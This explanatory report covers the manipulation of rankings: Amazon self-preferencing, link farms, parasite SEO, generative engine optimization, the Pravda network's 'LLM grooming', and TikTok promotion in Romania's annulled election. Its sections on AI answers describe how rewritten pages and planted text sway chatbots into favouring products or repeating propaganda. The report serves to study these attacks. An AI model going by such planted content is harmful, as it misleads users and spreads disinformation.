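Another allegation matters more for prices. The FTC says that Amazon looks for lower prices on other websites and punishes sellers who offer them, by taking away the default-seller box or burying their products in search. Suppose a seller charges $20 for a lamp on Amazon, pays $8 in fees and keeps $12. On its own website the fees are only $3, so it could charge $16 and keep $13. If it would lose the box on Amazon by doing so, the seller will probably charge $20 on both sites, and then even shoppers who never use Amazon pay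 more.

Amazon responds that no shopkeeper would promote a bad deal. Featuring a $20 lamp that is cheaper elsewhere, the company says, would mislead customers and damage their trust in Amazon's prices. It also says that if the FTC wins its case, customers will see fewer products, higher prices and slower deliveries.

Each side describes a real effect. Withholding the Buy Box from an overpriced offer protects the shopper looking at it today, but when the seller responds by raising its price elsewhere, the rule also shields Amazon from cheaper competitors. The court will need evidence of how sellers responded, which a study of search results cannot provide.

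Judge John Chun let most of the case go ahead in autumn 2024 and later scheduled a trial for February 2027. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a separate FTC case about how it signed people up for Prime.

### Telling favouritism from a judgement of quality

A platform could test its ranking software for favouritism by labelling one of its own products as a rival's, changing nothing else, and running the software again. If the product ranks lower, ownership was helping it. Google's shopping box would have failed this test, because the demotion rules would have applied to a rival with the same content. The test can miss indirect favouritism. For example, a ranker that rewards use of the platform's own delivery service may favour the platform's products without using ownership as an input.

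Another method is to compare results at the same position. Suppose that 6% of shoppers buy a rival's product when it appears third, but only 4% buy an Amazon-brand product there, with similar prices and return rates. Amazon's products would then seem to be getting third place too easily. Averages can mislead, because a few outstanding products can raise a group's average even if many others in the group are weak. The best comparison is therefore between products that only just earned the position.

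Researchers without access to the ranking software can show people different versions of a results page and see which they prefer. Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues did this with Google's results for local businesses in *Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* (2015). One version had Google's usual map and listings, with only Google's own reviews. In the other, the listings came from whichever review sites Google's ordinary ranking placed highest. People were about 40% more likely to engage with the second version. Yelp, a competing review site, backed the study and its data scientists took part, so an independent replication would be valuable. The design is still good because it keeps the convenient box of listings and changes only whose content fills it.

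Profit gives a platform a reason to depart from what shoppers prefer. In this made-up example, Amazon has to choose which of two packs of batteries to show first:

| | Amazon's own brand | Rival brand |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who buy if it comes first | 10% | 12% |
| Amazon's earnings per sale | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Amazon's earnings per 100 shoppers | $20.00 | $18.00 |

The rival's batteries rank first by likely purchases, but Amazon's own brand ranks first by Amazon's earnings. Amazon could remove this conflict by raising its fees. If it earned $1.80 from each sale of the rival's batteries, they would bring in $21.60 and take first place, but the rival might pass the higher fee on to customers. A ban on self-preferencing could therefore lead to a fairer order and higher prices. Amazon also has some reason to limit how much it favors its own brand, because people who keep buying disappointing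 batteries may start shopping elsewhere.

Consumers can gain when a platform promotes its own products. A house brand may be cheaper because no separate brand owner takes a profit, and a flight table at the top of a search page saves time. But a useful feature can also increase the platform's revenue. In *Design of Search Engine Services* (2016), Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai compared similar searches with and without Google's flight box. The box increased clicks on paid advertisements by more than half and reduced clicks on unpaid results by about as much. This gave travel companies more reason to pay for visitors they had been getting free.

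In a later experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers. These shoppers mostly bought similar products on Amazon rather than turning to other retailers, so the brands seem neither to help nor to harm an individual shopper much. The experiment could not show the effect of removing the brands for everyone, since competitors might then raise their prices.

In *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?* (2022), Andrei Hagiu, Tat-How Teh and Julian Wright modelled a ban on platforms selling on their own marketplaces. They found that it would often leave consumers worse off, even if the platform favours its own products and copies those of others, because the platform's presence helps keep prices down. Banning the favouritism and copying directly worked better in their model. But regulators would have to be able to recognise favouritism,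 and the purchase and return data they would need belong to the platform.

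## How outsiders game search engines and AI answers

A shop that cannot change Google's ranking software can still change what the software measures. Any signal that brings visitors is worth money, so people will fake it whenever that costs less than providing the quality it is supposed to indicate. The search engine then discounts the fakes or finds another signal, and the fakers adapt. This has gone on longest with links between web pages.

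### Links as votes

PageRank, Google's original method of scoring pages by their links, treats each link as a vote, on the assumption that people link to pages they find useful. If a page with no incoming links has one point, the formula is:

score = 1 + 0.85 × (sum of score ÷ number of links, for every page that links to this one)

The 0.85 is the probability that an imaginary reader follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. The random jump is the weakness, because it gives even a page that nobody links to its one point.

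Suppose each page passes on 85% of its points, split equally among its links. A newspaper page with 10,000 points and 50 links, one of them to a mattress shop, gives the shop 170 points. A rival shop sets up 1,000 worthless pages that start with one point each and link only to the rival's page, which gains 850 points on top of its own one. If the rival's page then links back to all 1,000 and to nothing else, the points circulate and its score rises from 851 to about 3,070.

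Such a collection of pages is a *link farm*. Shops could also buy links on real websites, and spammers left them in blog comments or broke into other people's sites to insert them. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) says link spam is probably the most common forbidden tactic in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting sites more visitors from search engines. Much of SEO is legitimate, since search engines encourage practices such as clear headings.

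In 2005 Google and its competitors introduced a tag that website owners could add to a link so that it would not count toward the linked page's ranking. Google's Penguin update of 2012 demoted sites that relied on manipulative links, and from 2016 the software mostly ignored such links instead. Demoting a site for manipulative links gives its competitors a reason to buy links that point to it. Ignoring the links avoids that problem, but a site that buys them to cheat then risks only the money it spent.

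The American department store J.C. Penney was the best-known offender. Around Christmas 2010 it ranked first on Google for "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs", and it beat Samsonite's own website for "Samsonite carry on luggage". David Segal of The New York Times asked a search specialist, Doug Pierce, to investigate, and Pierce found about 2,000 pages with links to Penney's site, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. After Segal showed Google the evidence in February 2011, its staff manually lowered Penney's rankings, and within two hours Penney's luggage page fell from first place to 71st. Penney said it had not authorised the links and dismissed its search consultants.

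Penney sold dresses and luggage, so shoppers may have lost little. The main victims were competing shops, which missed a season's visitors because Google's automatic defences had failed for months.

### A year of product reviews

Product reviews attract spam because many review sites earn money through *affiliate links*, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues repeatedly ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from August 2022 to September 2023. They saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple search engine built for research that matches words and covers 200 million popular pages.

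| Search engine | Result pages with affiliate links | Spam among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

ChatNoir's 18% is a fairer comparison than the 2.35% of all English-language pages in its collection that had affiliate links, because most web pages don't review anything. It suggests that commercial search engines favour pages with affiliate links, or that the pages' owners have learned what ranks well on them. On average, pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording. But affiliate links are not in themselves a sign of dishonesty, and some careful reviewers depend on them.

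Bevendorff and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether Google is getting worse. Spam sites often disappeared from its results within two weeks of an update, but affiliate pages then slowly became more common again. Over the whole year, affiliate spam decreased somewhat on Google and more on Bing, which had more of it to begin with. Vocabulary became more repetitive on all three search engines, which the researchers interpret as a sign of declining quality.

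Later measurements also give little sign that Google's updates solve the problem. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that three general updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the sites Google returned, although individual results changed a great deal. For a typical query in one set, only 36% of the addresses returned in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. Google released further spam updates in August and September 2026.

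Outside researchers may soon find it harder to measure manipulation of search results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has sent altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. Estimates of the share of pages affected range from 5% to 20%, depending on the tracking company. Studies like Bevendorff and colleagues' rely on the same kind of automated searching, so future ones will have to check that their results match what ordinary users see.

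### Borrowed reputations

Bevendorff and colleagues noticed that most of the new sites entering the most common results were magazines. They inferred that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable publication was profitable. Marketers call a more deliberate version "parasite SEO". Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its pages, which then rank well because of the host's reputation.

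In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google banned sites from publishing third-party pages "with little or no first-party oversight" to exploit the site's standing in search. This original version of the rule took effect on 5 May that year. Google also banned buying an expired web address for its reputation, as when a casino site takes over the address of a former medical site, and mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them.

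Publishers could initially defend a section of third-party content by showing that they supervised it. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) removed that defence in November. Third-party content meant to exploit the host site's ranking now broke the policy, however closely the host was involved. Freelance articles and affiliate links did not break the policy by themselves.

The rule therefore depends on purpose, which is hard to judge from a web page. A newspaper may run a voucher section supplied by an outside company both because readers like vouchers and because the section ranks well. Google decides which motive matters more and can then impose a *manual action*, a penalty that lowers the section in search results or removes it from them.

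ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission in April 2025 that Google's anti-spam policy was hurting its revenue, and other European publishers raised similar concerns, according to The Current. On 13 November 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which also forbids Google to favour its own services. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable.

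Google offered changes in May 2026 and announced its solution in August, in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that the section ranks independently over time. Elsewhere these penalties continue, so the same page can rank differently depending on where the searcher is, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*.

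Separating a section from the rest of a site removes the boost it gets from the site's reputation, while penalising it can lower its score further. Suppose a newspaper's voucher page would score 40 on an unknown website and gets another 30 from the newspaper's reputation. Separation removes the 30, leaving 40. A penalty might cut the score to 10, below what the same page would earn on the unknown website.

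Separation seems the better answer to the publishers' complaint, because it removes the unfair ranking advantage without requiring Google to guess anyone's motive. But it is a weaker deterrent, because a publisher that rents out its name keeps whatever it earned before Google's software removed that advantage. Readers who reach the page some other way may also still think the newspaper vouches for the lender.

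Google still issues the penalties but has limited where they apply. *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed the policy's "repeal", a word that overstates the change. The Commission said it would monitor whether the new approach complies with the law.

### One answer from a few pages

Many people now get an AI-written answer instead of choosing among links. A service such as ChatGPT or Perplexity typically searches the web, passes a few pages to a language model and shows the user one reply, usually with citations. An ordinary results page shows the reader a planted article alongside nine others. If that article is one of five pages used for an AI answer, it supplies a fifth of the material, and perhaps all the relevant material if the other four don't address the question.

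Unlike older search spam, the planted page also doesn't have to persuade human visitors. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps one network built to influence AI answers, says these answers offer "a path that needs no reader at all".

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, *generative engine optimization*. They compiled 10,000 queries, each with the text of Google's top five results. For a test set of 1,000 queries, they had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in various ways, then had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, answer the query from all five. They measured a page's visibility by counting the words in the answer's sentences that cited it, giving more weight to earlier sentences. In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about twice as much as the last.

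The five pages' visibility scores add up to 100, so they average 20. The unedited pages scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a 41% gain, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Smoother prose helped almost as much as statistics. Repeating the query's keywords, a standard trick in older search spam, lowered the score to 17.7. The pattern was similar on Perplexity, a live service, but the gains were smaller on the same measure.

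Low-ranked pages gained the most. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five sources, the fifth-ranked page became 115% more visible and the top-ranked page 30% less visible. They see this as an opportunity for small businesses that cannot attract as many links as large ones, but it is equally an opportunity for a spammer who can get a page into fifth place.

Some of these gains could reflect real improvement, since a page with good sources and figures deserves more attention. But the language model that rewrote the pages did not have to research anything. In one of the paper's examples, it added an unsourced claim of a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots over a decade. If that is typical, the answering model was favoring pages that only looked better supported.

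### Tests on current products

A test from November 2026 supports that suspicion. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands of unusual products and put six web pages online for each. One page had a plain description and customer reviews, and each of the other five had a version rewritten by a different optimisation method. Each brand's six pages gave the same product specifications, and their prices were within 0.2% of a base price. The researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok to read all six pages and rank the products.

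The most successful method, CORE, revises text repeatedly according to how language models rank it. The text it revised came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. The ChatGPT figure may be inflated, because the researchers had used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve CORE's weaker entries. The results also depended on the order of the links, with CORE's text coming first on ChatGPT 74% of the time in one fixed order and 94% in the reverse order.

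A separate check compared the numbers in the rewritten descriptions with the product specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics, but only six of the other 320. That method, which had worked well in 2023, seems to have produced unsupported or contradictory numbers every time.

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model that received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, most often ranked the plain original first and put CORE's version last on average. This shows that a capable model does not always favour optimised text, though the comparison does not explain why Claude didn't. A seller would also have trouble optimising for every service, since any two of the three live products chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands.

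These results apply only to the last stage of an AI search. Kong and colleagues gave the services the pages' addresses, so the services did not have to find them among millions of others. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research in the field likewise fixes the set of retrieved pages in advance. Rewriting a page to make the model favour it has no effect if the search stage never selects the page, so older defences against spam still matter. The six products were also equally good, so little except the wording distinguished them. The test does not show that clever wording would lift a bad product over a good one.

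In May 2026, Google said that its existing spam policies also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and it warned against manipulating mentions of a brand to influence AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). Enforcing these policies depends on detecting violations, and a paragraph with invented statistics is much harder to tell apart from ordinary writing than a farm of 1,000 empty pages is. Checking a page's figures against an independent source would catch some invented statistics. Shuffling the retrieved pages and asking the model again would expose rankings that depend on the order of the pages, but it would require more computing.

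### The Pravda network

Propagandists can game search engines and AI answers just as shops can. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Yet The Decoder cites traffic estimates of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of its sites.

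In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The group called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of text in the hope that large language models will absorb it. The network's low traffic fits this theory, but automatic republishing takes so little effort that the operators might carry on without much of a plan.

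NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the idea in March 2025 by asking ten chatbots about each of 15 false stories that the network had spread. It phrased the questions in three ways: neutrally, as if the story were true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation would. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In most cases where the chatbots cited such sites, they also warned that the claims were disputed.

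The choice of questions could explain most of the gap. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood one time in three when a story has appeared almost nowhere except on the network's sites, and one time in fifty when reputable outlets have covered the subject. A test made up entirely of obscure stories would give a rate of 33%, while a test of the same chatbot with one obscure story among 13 would give about 4%. NewsGuard selected stories because the network had spread them, and in a third of its questions it invited the chatbot to misbehave. Alyukov and colleagues asked about a wider range of claims.

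The tests differed in other ways too. NewsGuard included several smaller chatbots, and companies may have fixed some failures before the academics ran their test. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. Estimating that would require a sample of real users' questions.

Alyukov and colleagues blame the remaining failures on *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If the network's article is the only one that matches a question, a chatbot that searches the web will find it even if no one planned that. Data voids explain answers that link to the network better than grooming does, because a link suggests that the chatbot found the page in a search rather than learned the story in training.

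The network can still do harm. Anyone who invents a story also creates a data void, since no reputable outlet has written about an event that never happened. Lawfare describes how repeating distinctive terms across fringe sites can exploit such a gap. The two explanations point to different remedies. If the problem is in the training data, AI companies need to filter what their models learn from. If it is in the search results, they can exclude the network's sites or train the model to tell users when it finds no reliable source, and journalists can fill the gap.

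Filling the gap with fact-checks seems to work. When UTS put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot in late 2025, both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. One of the stories was that Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) lists no references to the Pravda network for that question in the academic test. But by then the story had been in the news as an example of disinformation, so chatbots would probably do worse on a new falsehood than they did in these retests.

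## TikTok and Romania's annulled presidential election

Propagandists can also manipulate recommender systems, which show messages to people who never searched for them. The best-known case is Romania's 2024 presidential election, which a court annulled partly because of covert promotion on TikTok. There is good evidence that supporters secretly paid for some of this promotion and weaker evidence that Russia directed it. Nobody has reliably estimated how many votes it changed.

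### From the first round to the rerun

Călin Georgescu, a right-wing populist who ran as an independent, came first in the vote on 24 November 2024, although he had been in single figures in most published polls.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu, independent | 2,120,401 | 22.94% |
| Elena Lasconi, centre-right | 1,772,500 | 19.18% |
| Marcel Ciolacu, Social Democrat prime minister | 1,769,760 | 19.15% |

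Georgescu and Lasconi were due to meet in a runoff on 8 December. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and then confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence service and interior ministry documents about the campaign.

The court annulled the entire election on 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that the decision was unanimous and rested partly on the intelligence findings. The judges held that opaque digital promotion and undeclared funding had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

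In March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the court upheld the ban. George Simion, a nationalist whom Georgescu supported, won 41% in the first round on 4 May. He lost the runoff two weeks later to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

### How to push a video into strangers' feeds

TikTok's "For You" feed is mostly videos from accounts the user does not follow. The system generally shows a new video to a small audience first, then to a larger one if enough of them watch to the end, comment or share.

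Suppose, to simplify, that TikTok shows a video to 1,000 people and promotes it further if at least 4% of them comment. Thirty ordinary viewers comment, so the video fails. If 20 coordinated accounts also watch and comment, the rate rises to 50 in 1,020, or 4.9%, and TikTok shows the video to 10,000 more people. If ordinary viewers still comment at a rate of 3%, passing the same test now takes 105 coordinated accounts. A video therefore needs the fewest fake comments at the start. One that reaches millions has either interested real people or received fake engagement on a far larger scale.

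Coordinated accounts can also repeat a candidate's name and hashtags under popular videos on other subjects. This makes the name appear to be trending, and curious users who search for it add genuine engagement.

Paid influencers are harder for a platform to detect because their followers are real. A follower who likes a paid video sends the same signal as one who likes a sincere video. Viewers of live streams can also buy virtual "gifts", which the streamer can exchange for money. A large gift can move the stream up TikTok's rankings, where more people will find it.

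### Who paid for the promotion

The strongest evidence is about money, because payments leave records. Most of it concerns Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman known on TikTok as "bogpr". Prosecutors indicted him in October 2026 for bribing voters (Pușcaș, 2026, *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters*). They allege that between 13 October and 27 November 2024 he gave 868 TikTok gifts, worth $251,065, to 105 users. He also allegedly sent $39,160 in cryptocurrency to two people. Some of the money went to influencers, and prosecutors say he disguised these payments as rewards for creative activities during long live streams. He also gave gifts to viewers who declared their support for Georgescu, and users came to believe that voting for him would earn them one.

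Investigators also recovered Peșchir's messages. Eleven days before the first round, he wrote to someone in Georgescu's campaign that he had "a few ideas and a lot of money", according to Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou”* (2026). Over the following days he discussed influencers, tests on several accounts and ways to make Georgescu more visible, and he boasted that he had put TikTok in checkmate. If the prosecutors' dates are right, he had started giving gifts a month before that first message, so the campaign may not have asked him to begin.

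Georgescu's side apparently knew of Peșchir later. *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Pricop, 2026) quotes a message to Peșchir from Georgescu's account: "I'm deleting the conversation. I advise you to do the same." Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

It is more certain that Peșchir paid TikTok users who promoted Georgescu than how much he paid them. The declassified documents give a figure of $381,000 for the month before the vote. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, reports that the request for his arrest mentioned millions of euros. The indictment's total is much lower, but it covers only benefits that prosecutors believe he gave to win votes, and he may have spent more on other promotion.

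Missing labels are also fairly easy to establish, since anyone could look at the videos. Romanian law requires campaign material to identify who paid for it, and TikTok bans paid political advertising, yet influencers posted paid election videos without that label. Romania's national security council also accused TikTok of favouring Georgescu by failing to mark him as a political candidate. TikTok denied treating his account differently from those of other candidates. Investigators would need TikTok's records of how it handled each candidate's account to settle that dispute.

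### The rival party's campaign

In one of the influencer campaigns described in the declassified documents, influencers listed the qualities of an ideal president under a hashtag meaning "balance and integrity". They didn't name anyone, but commenters then supplied Georgescu's name. The documents likened the campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, whose candidate was Nicolae Ciucă. The party's agency said someone had changed the hashtag it had requested. Buciu's article on the Peșchir case, published nearly two years later, also describes a campaign for Ciucă that others diverted to help Georgescu.

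This finding weakens the intelligence services' account, because they had treated a domestic party's spending as a sign of a foreign operation. Georgescu's supporters may still have deliberately taken over the Liberals' campaign. The finding also shows that an influencer who accepted money to praise an unnamed president could help a candidate they had never heard of.

### Fake accounts and Russia

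The declassified documents describe a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 but had done little before those two weeks. The intelligence service published its conclusions without listing the accounts or including their posts, so outsiders could not check whether the accounts were run by bots, paid workers or enthusiastic supporters.

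TikTok's own disclosures partly support the claim. Soon after the vote, it reported removing a network of only 78 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and had fewer than 2,000 followers between them. It later disclosed that in December 2024 it had removed a network of more than 27,000 accounts. That network had used a seller of fake engagement to post comments promoting Georgescu and Simion's party, AUR. TikTok said it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

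These removals are good evidence of large-scale coordination, since TikTok had little reason to invent a failure of its own defences. They don't establish that the 27,000 accounts were the ones the intelligence service had counted. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of reach, because one popular influencer reaches more people than 27,000 accounts whose comments nobody reads.

Evidence of Russian direction is weaker. The declassified documents described Russia's usual methods and pointed out similarities, but they contained no evidence of an order or payment from Moscow. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of "serious indications" of foreign interference through TikTok (*European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks*, The Diplomat, 2024). Georgescu denies any connection to Russia.

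One possible link to Russia is advertising money. Snoop reported that money from a Russian advertising business had gone to websites promoting Georgescu and AUR, according to The Insider's *Romanian ex-presidential candidate who benefited from Russian interference detained* (2026). That would show that Russian money helped friendly websites, but not that Russia ran the TikTok campaign. It also wouldn't be evidence for American politicians' main fear about TikTok, which is that China could control the feed through the app's owner.

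### What the courts and the EU had established by December 2026

No court had ruled on the TikTok promotion itself by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. Peșchir is awaiting trial. Even a conviction would establish only that he gave people benefits to win their votes. Prosecutors would not have to prove that his money changed TikTok's rankings or the election result.

News reports often mention Georgescu's criminal cases together with TikTok, but the cases concern other matters, and convictions in them would not show how he came first in 2024. One trial concerns an alleged plan, made after the annulment, to turn protests in Bucharest violent (Mediafax, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*, 2026). In another, he is accused of spreading fascist propaganda (Ciobanu, *Călin Georgescu, în boxa acuzaților în procesul de propagandă legionară*, 2026). In November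 prosecutors indicted him in a €1 million fraud case, according to *Romanian prosecutors indict former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu* (2026).

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to investigate whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case covers how open the recommender system was to coordinated or automated manipulation, and TikTok's policies on political advertisements and paid political content.

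Nearly two years later, the Commission was still asking TikTok for information and would not describe its checks (Costache (2026), *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that other European elections could provide more evidence, which may partly explain the delay. Separately, in November 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of doing too little about the risks its recommender poses to mental health (Europa FM (2026), *Platforma TikTok, vizată de o investigație a Comisiei Europene*).

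In September 2026, with the outcome still pending, the European Parliament voted 420 to 220 for a report on defending democracy from interference, and supporters used the annulled election as an argument for it, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026).

### Was the court right to annul the election?

Defenders of the ruling argue that an election can be unfair even if nobody can count the votes that cheating changed. Because ballots are secret, a court will almost never have such a count. If courts required one, a candidate could break the rules on funding and labelling, win, and keep the victory. The judges also had only two days before the runoff, after which annulment would have meant removing a president-elect.

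Critics reply that the court cancelled more than nine million votes without showing that covert promotion had changed enough of them to matter. One critic, Lasconi, had a place in the runoff and called the decision illegal and immoral. The court acted on its own initiative, only four days after confirming the result. A low standard of proof could also invite abuse, because a losing party would have a reason to buy fake accounts to promote its opponent and get the victory voided. The Liberals apparently had no such plan, but their campaign shows that a candidate can benefit from promotion that a rival paid for.

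The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published guidance on the annulment of elections by courts in January 2025, without ruling on the facts in Romania. It said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, when irregularities may have affected the outcome. It also said that a court's power to annul an election on its own initiative should be clearly regulated and limited to exceptional cases. The decision should give precise facts and reasons, and should not rest solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot verify. The Commission acknowledged that violations in online campaigns are particularly difficult to prove.

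"May have affected" is a much lower standard than proof that the promotion changed the result. It is easy to meet for second place because Lasconi beat Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes. If the promotion took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it could have decided who would face Georgescu.

The ruling is weaker on the quality of its evidence. The public could read the declassified documents but could not verify the number of accounts or who controlled them, and journalists soon undermined one of the main examples. Peșchir's indictment has since greatly strengthened the claim of hidden payments, but the judges did not have that evidence in 2024, so it supports their suspicion more than the reasoning behind their decision.

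### How many votes did the feed move?

Without the covert promotion, Georgescu would have had to lose about 233,000 to 351,000 votes, or 11% to 17% of his total, to miss the runoff. The lower figure assumes that his lost voters would have split between Lasconi and Ciolacu in the way that hurt him most, and the higher one assumes that they would have stayed home or voted for minor candidates.

If manipulation put Georgescu's videos in front of three million voters who would not otherwise have seen them, between 8% and 12% of those voters would have had to vote for him because of the videos. That range lies between the effects that Epstein and Robertson's search experiments found for well-known and unfamiliar politicians. Georgescu was little known, which makes a large effect more plausible. But a short video among hundreds of others may sway voters much less than one-sided search results swayed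 undecided people.

The rerun gives a little evidence that voters really wanted such a candidate. Simion won 41%, nearly twice Georgescu's share, under much closer scrutiny. But by then the annulment had made Georgescu famous and angered many voters, so the rerun can't show how he would have done in 2024 without covert help.

A proper estimate would need three kinds of data.

| Question | Data needed | Who holds it |
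|---|---|---|
| Which reactions were fake or paid for? | Account, device and payment records | TikTok and, in part, Romanian investigators |
| Who saw the videos because of those reactions? | Recommendation logs and the ranking model of November 2024 | TikTok |
| Did seeing them change votes? | Viewing histories matched to surveys from before and after the vote | TikTok has the histories, and pollsters have some survey answers |

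With the first two, TikTok could rerun its ranking without the suspect reactions and see which users would no longer have received each video. The result would be approximate, because people's later reactions depended on what TikTok had already shown them. A random group of users whose feeds ignored the suspect accounts, like the group Twitter kept on the chronological feed, would have given a cleaner comparison, but nobody can create one after the election.

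The third kind of data is the hardest to get. Romania publishes results by polling station, but places with heavy and light TikTok use also differ in age, income and education, so comparing them would not isolate the app's effect. Researchers could ask voters to donate their viewing histories and say how they voted, but people's memories of 2024 are now mixed with two years of argument about the annulment.

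Some of TikTok's records should still exist. On 5 December 2024 the European Commission ordered the company to preserve data on risks to national elections held between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. The Commission can demand these records, but it could find TikTok in breach for managing the risks badly without estimating how many votes the feed changed.

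## Feeds re-ranked by researchers to reduce hostility

TikTok holds most of the records that would show how its ranking affected Romanian voters. On some other platforms, researchers can test a different ranking without the company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can change a web page before the user sees it. In two large experiments on Americans, extensions that moved hostile posts down or promoted constructive ones slightly reduced ill feeling between the parties. But the researchers were deliberately trying to change people's attitudes, so this may also be manipulation.

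### Changing a feed from outside

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe how they did this on X. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025. Their extension works in five steps:

1. A volunteer opens the "For You" feed, and X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts, including five advertisements.
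2. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards it to the researchers' server.
3. A small language model picks out the political posts.
4. A larger model, GPT-3.5, checks those posts for several kinds of hostility.
5. The server changes the order and returns the batch to the browser, which displays it as if X had chosen that order.

All this adds about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control group's posts go through the same process but come back in their original order, so the delay is the same for both groups.

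Extensions of this kind don't work inside phone apps. *Paper Skygest* (2026) notes that they can also often only reorder posts the platform has already selected. If X sends 35 angry posts, reordering them won't produce a calm feed, though researchers can get around this by adding posts from elsewhere.

### A week with less hostility, or more

Piccardi and colleagues looked for eight attitudes in each political post, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and refusal to accept facts that favour the other side. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the experiment.

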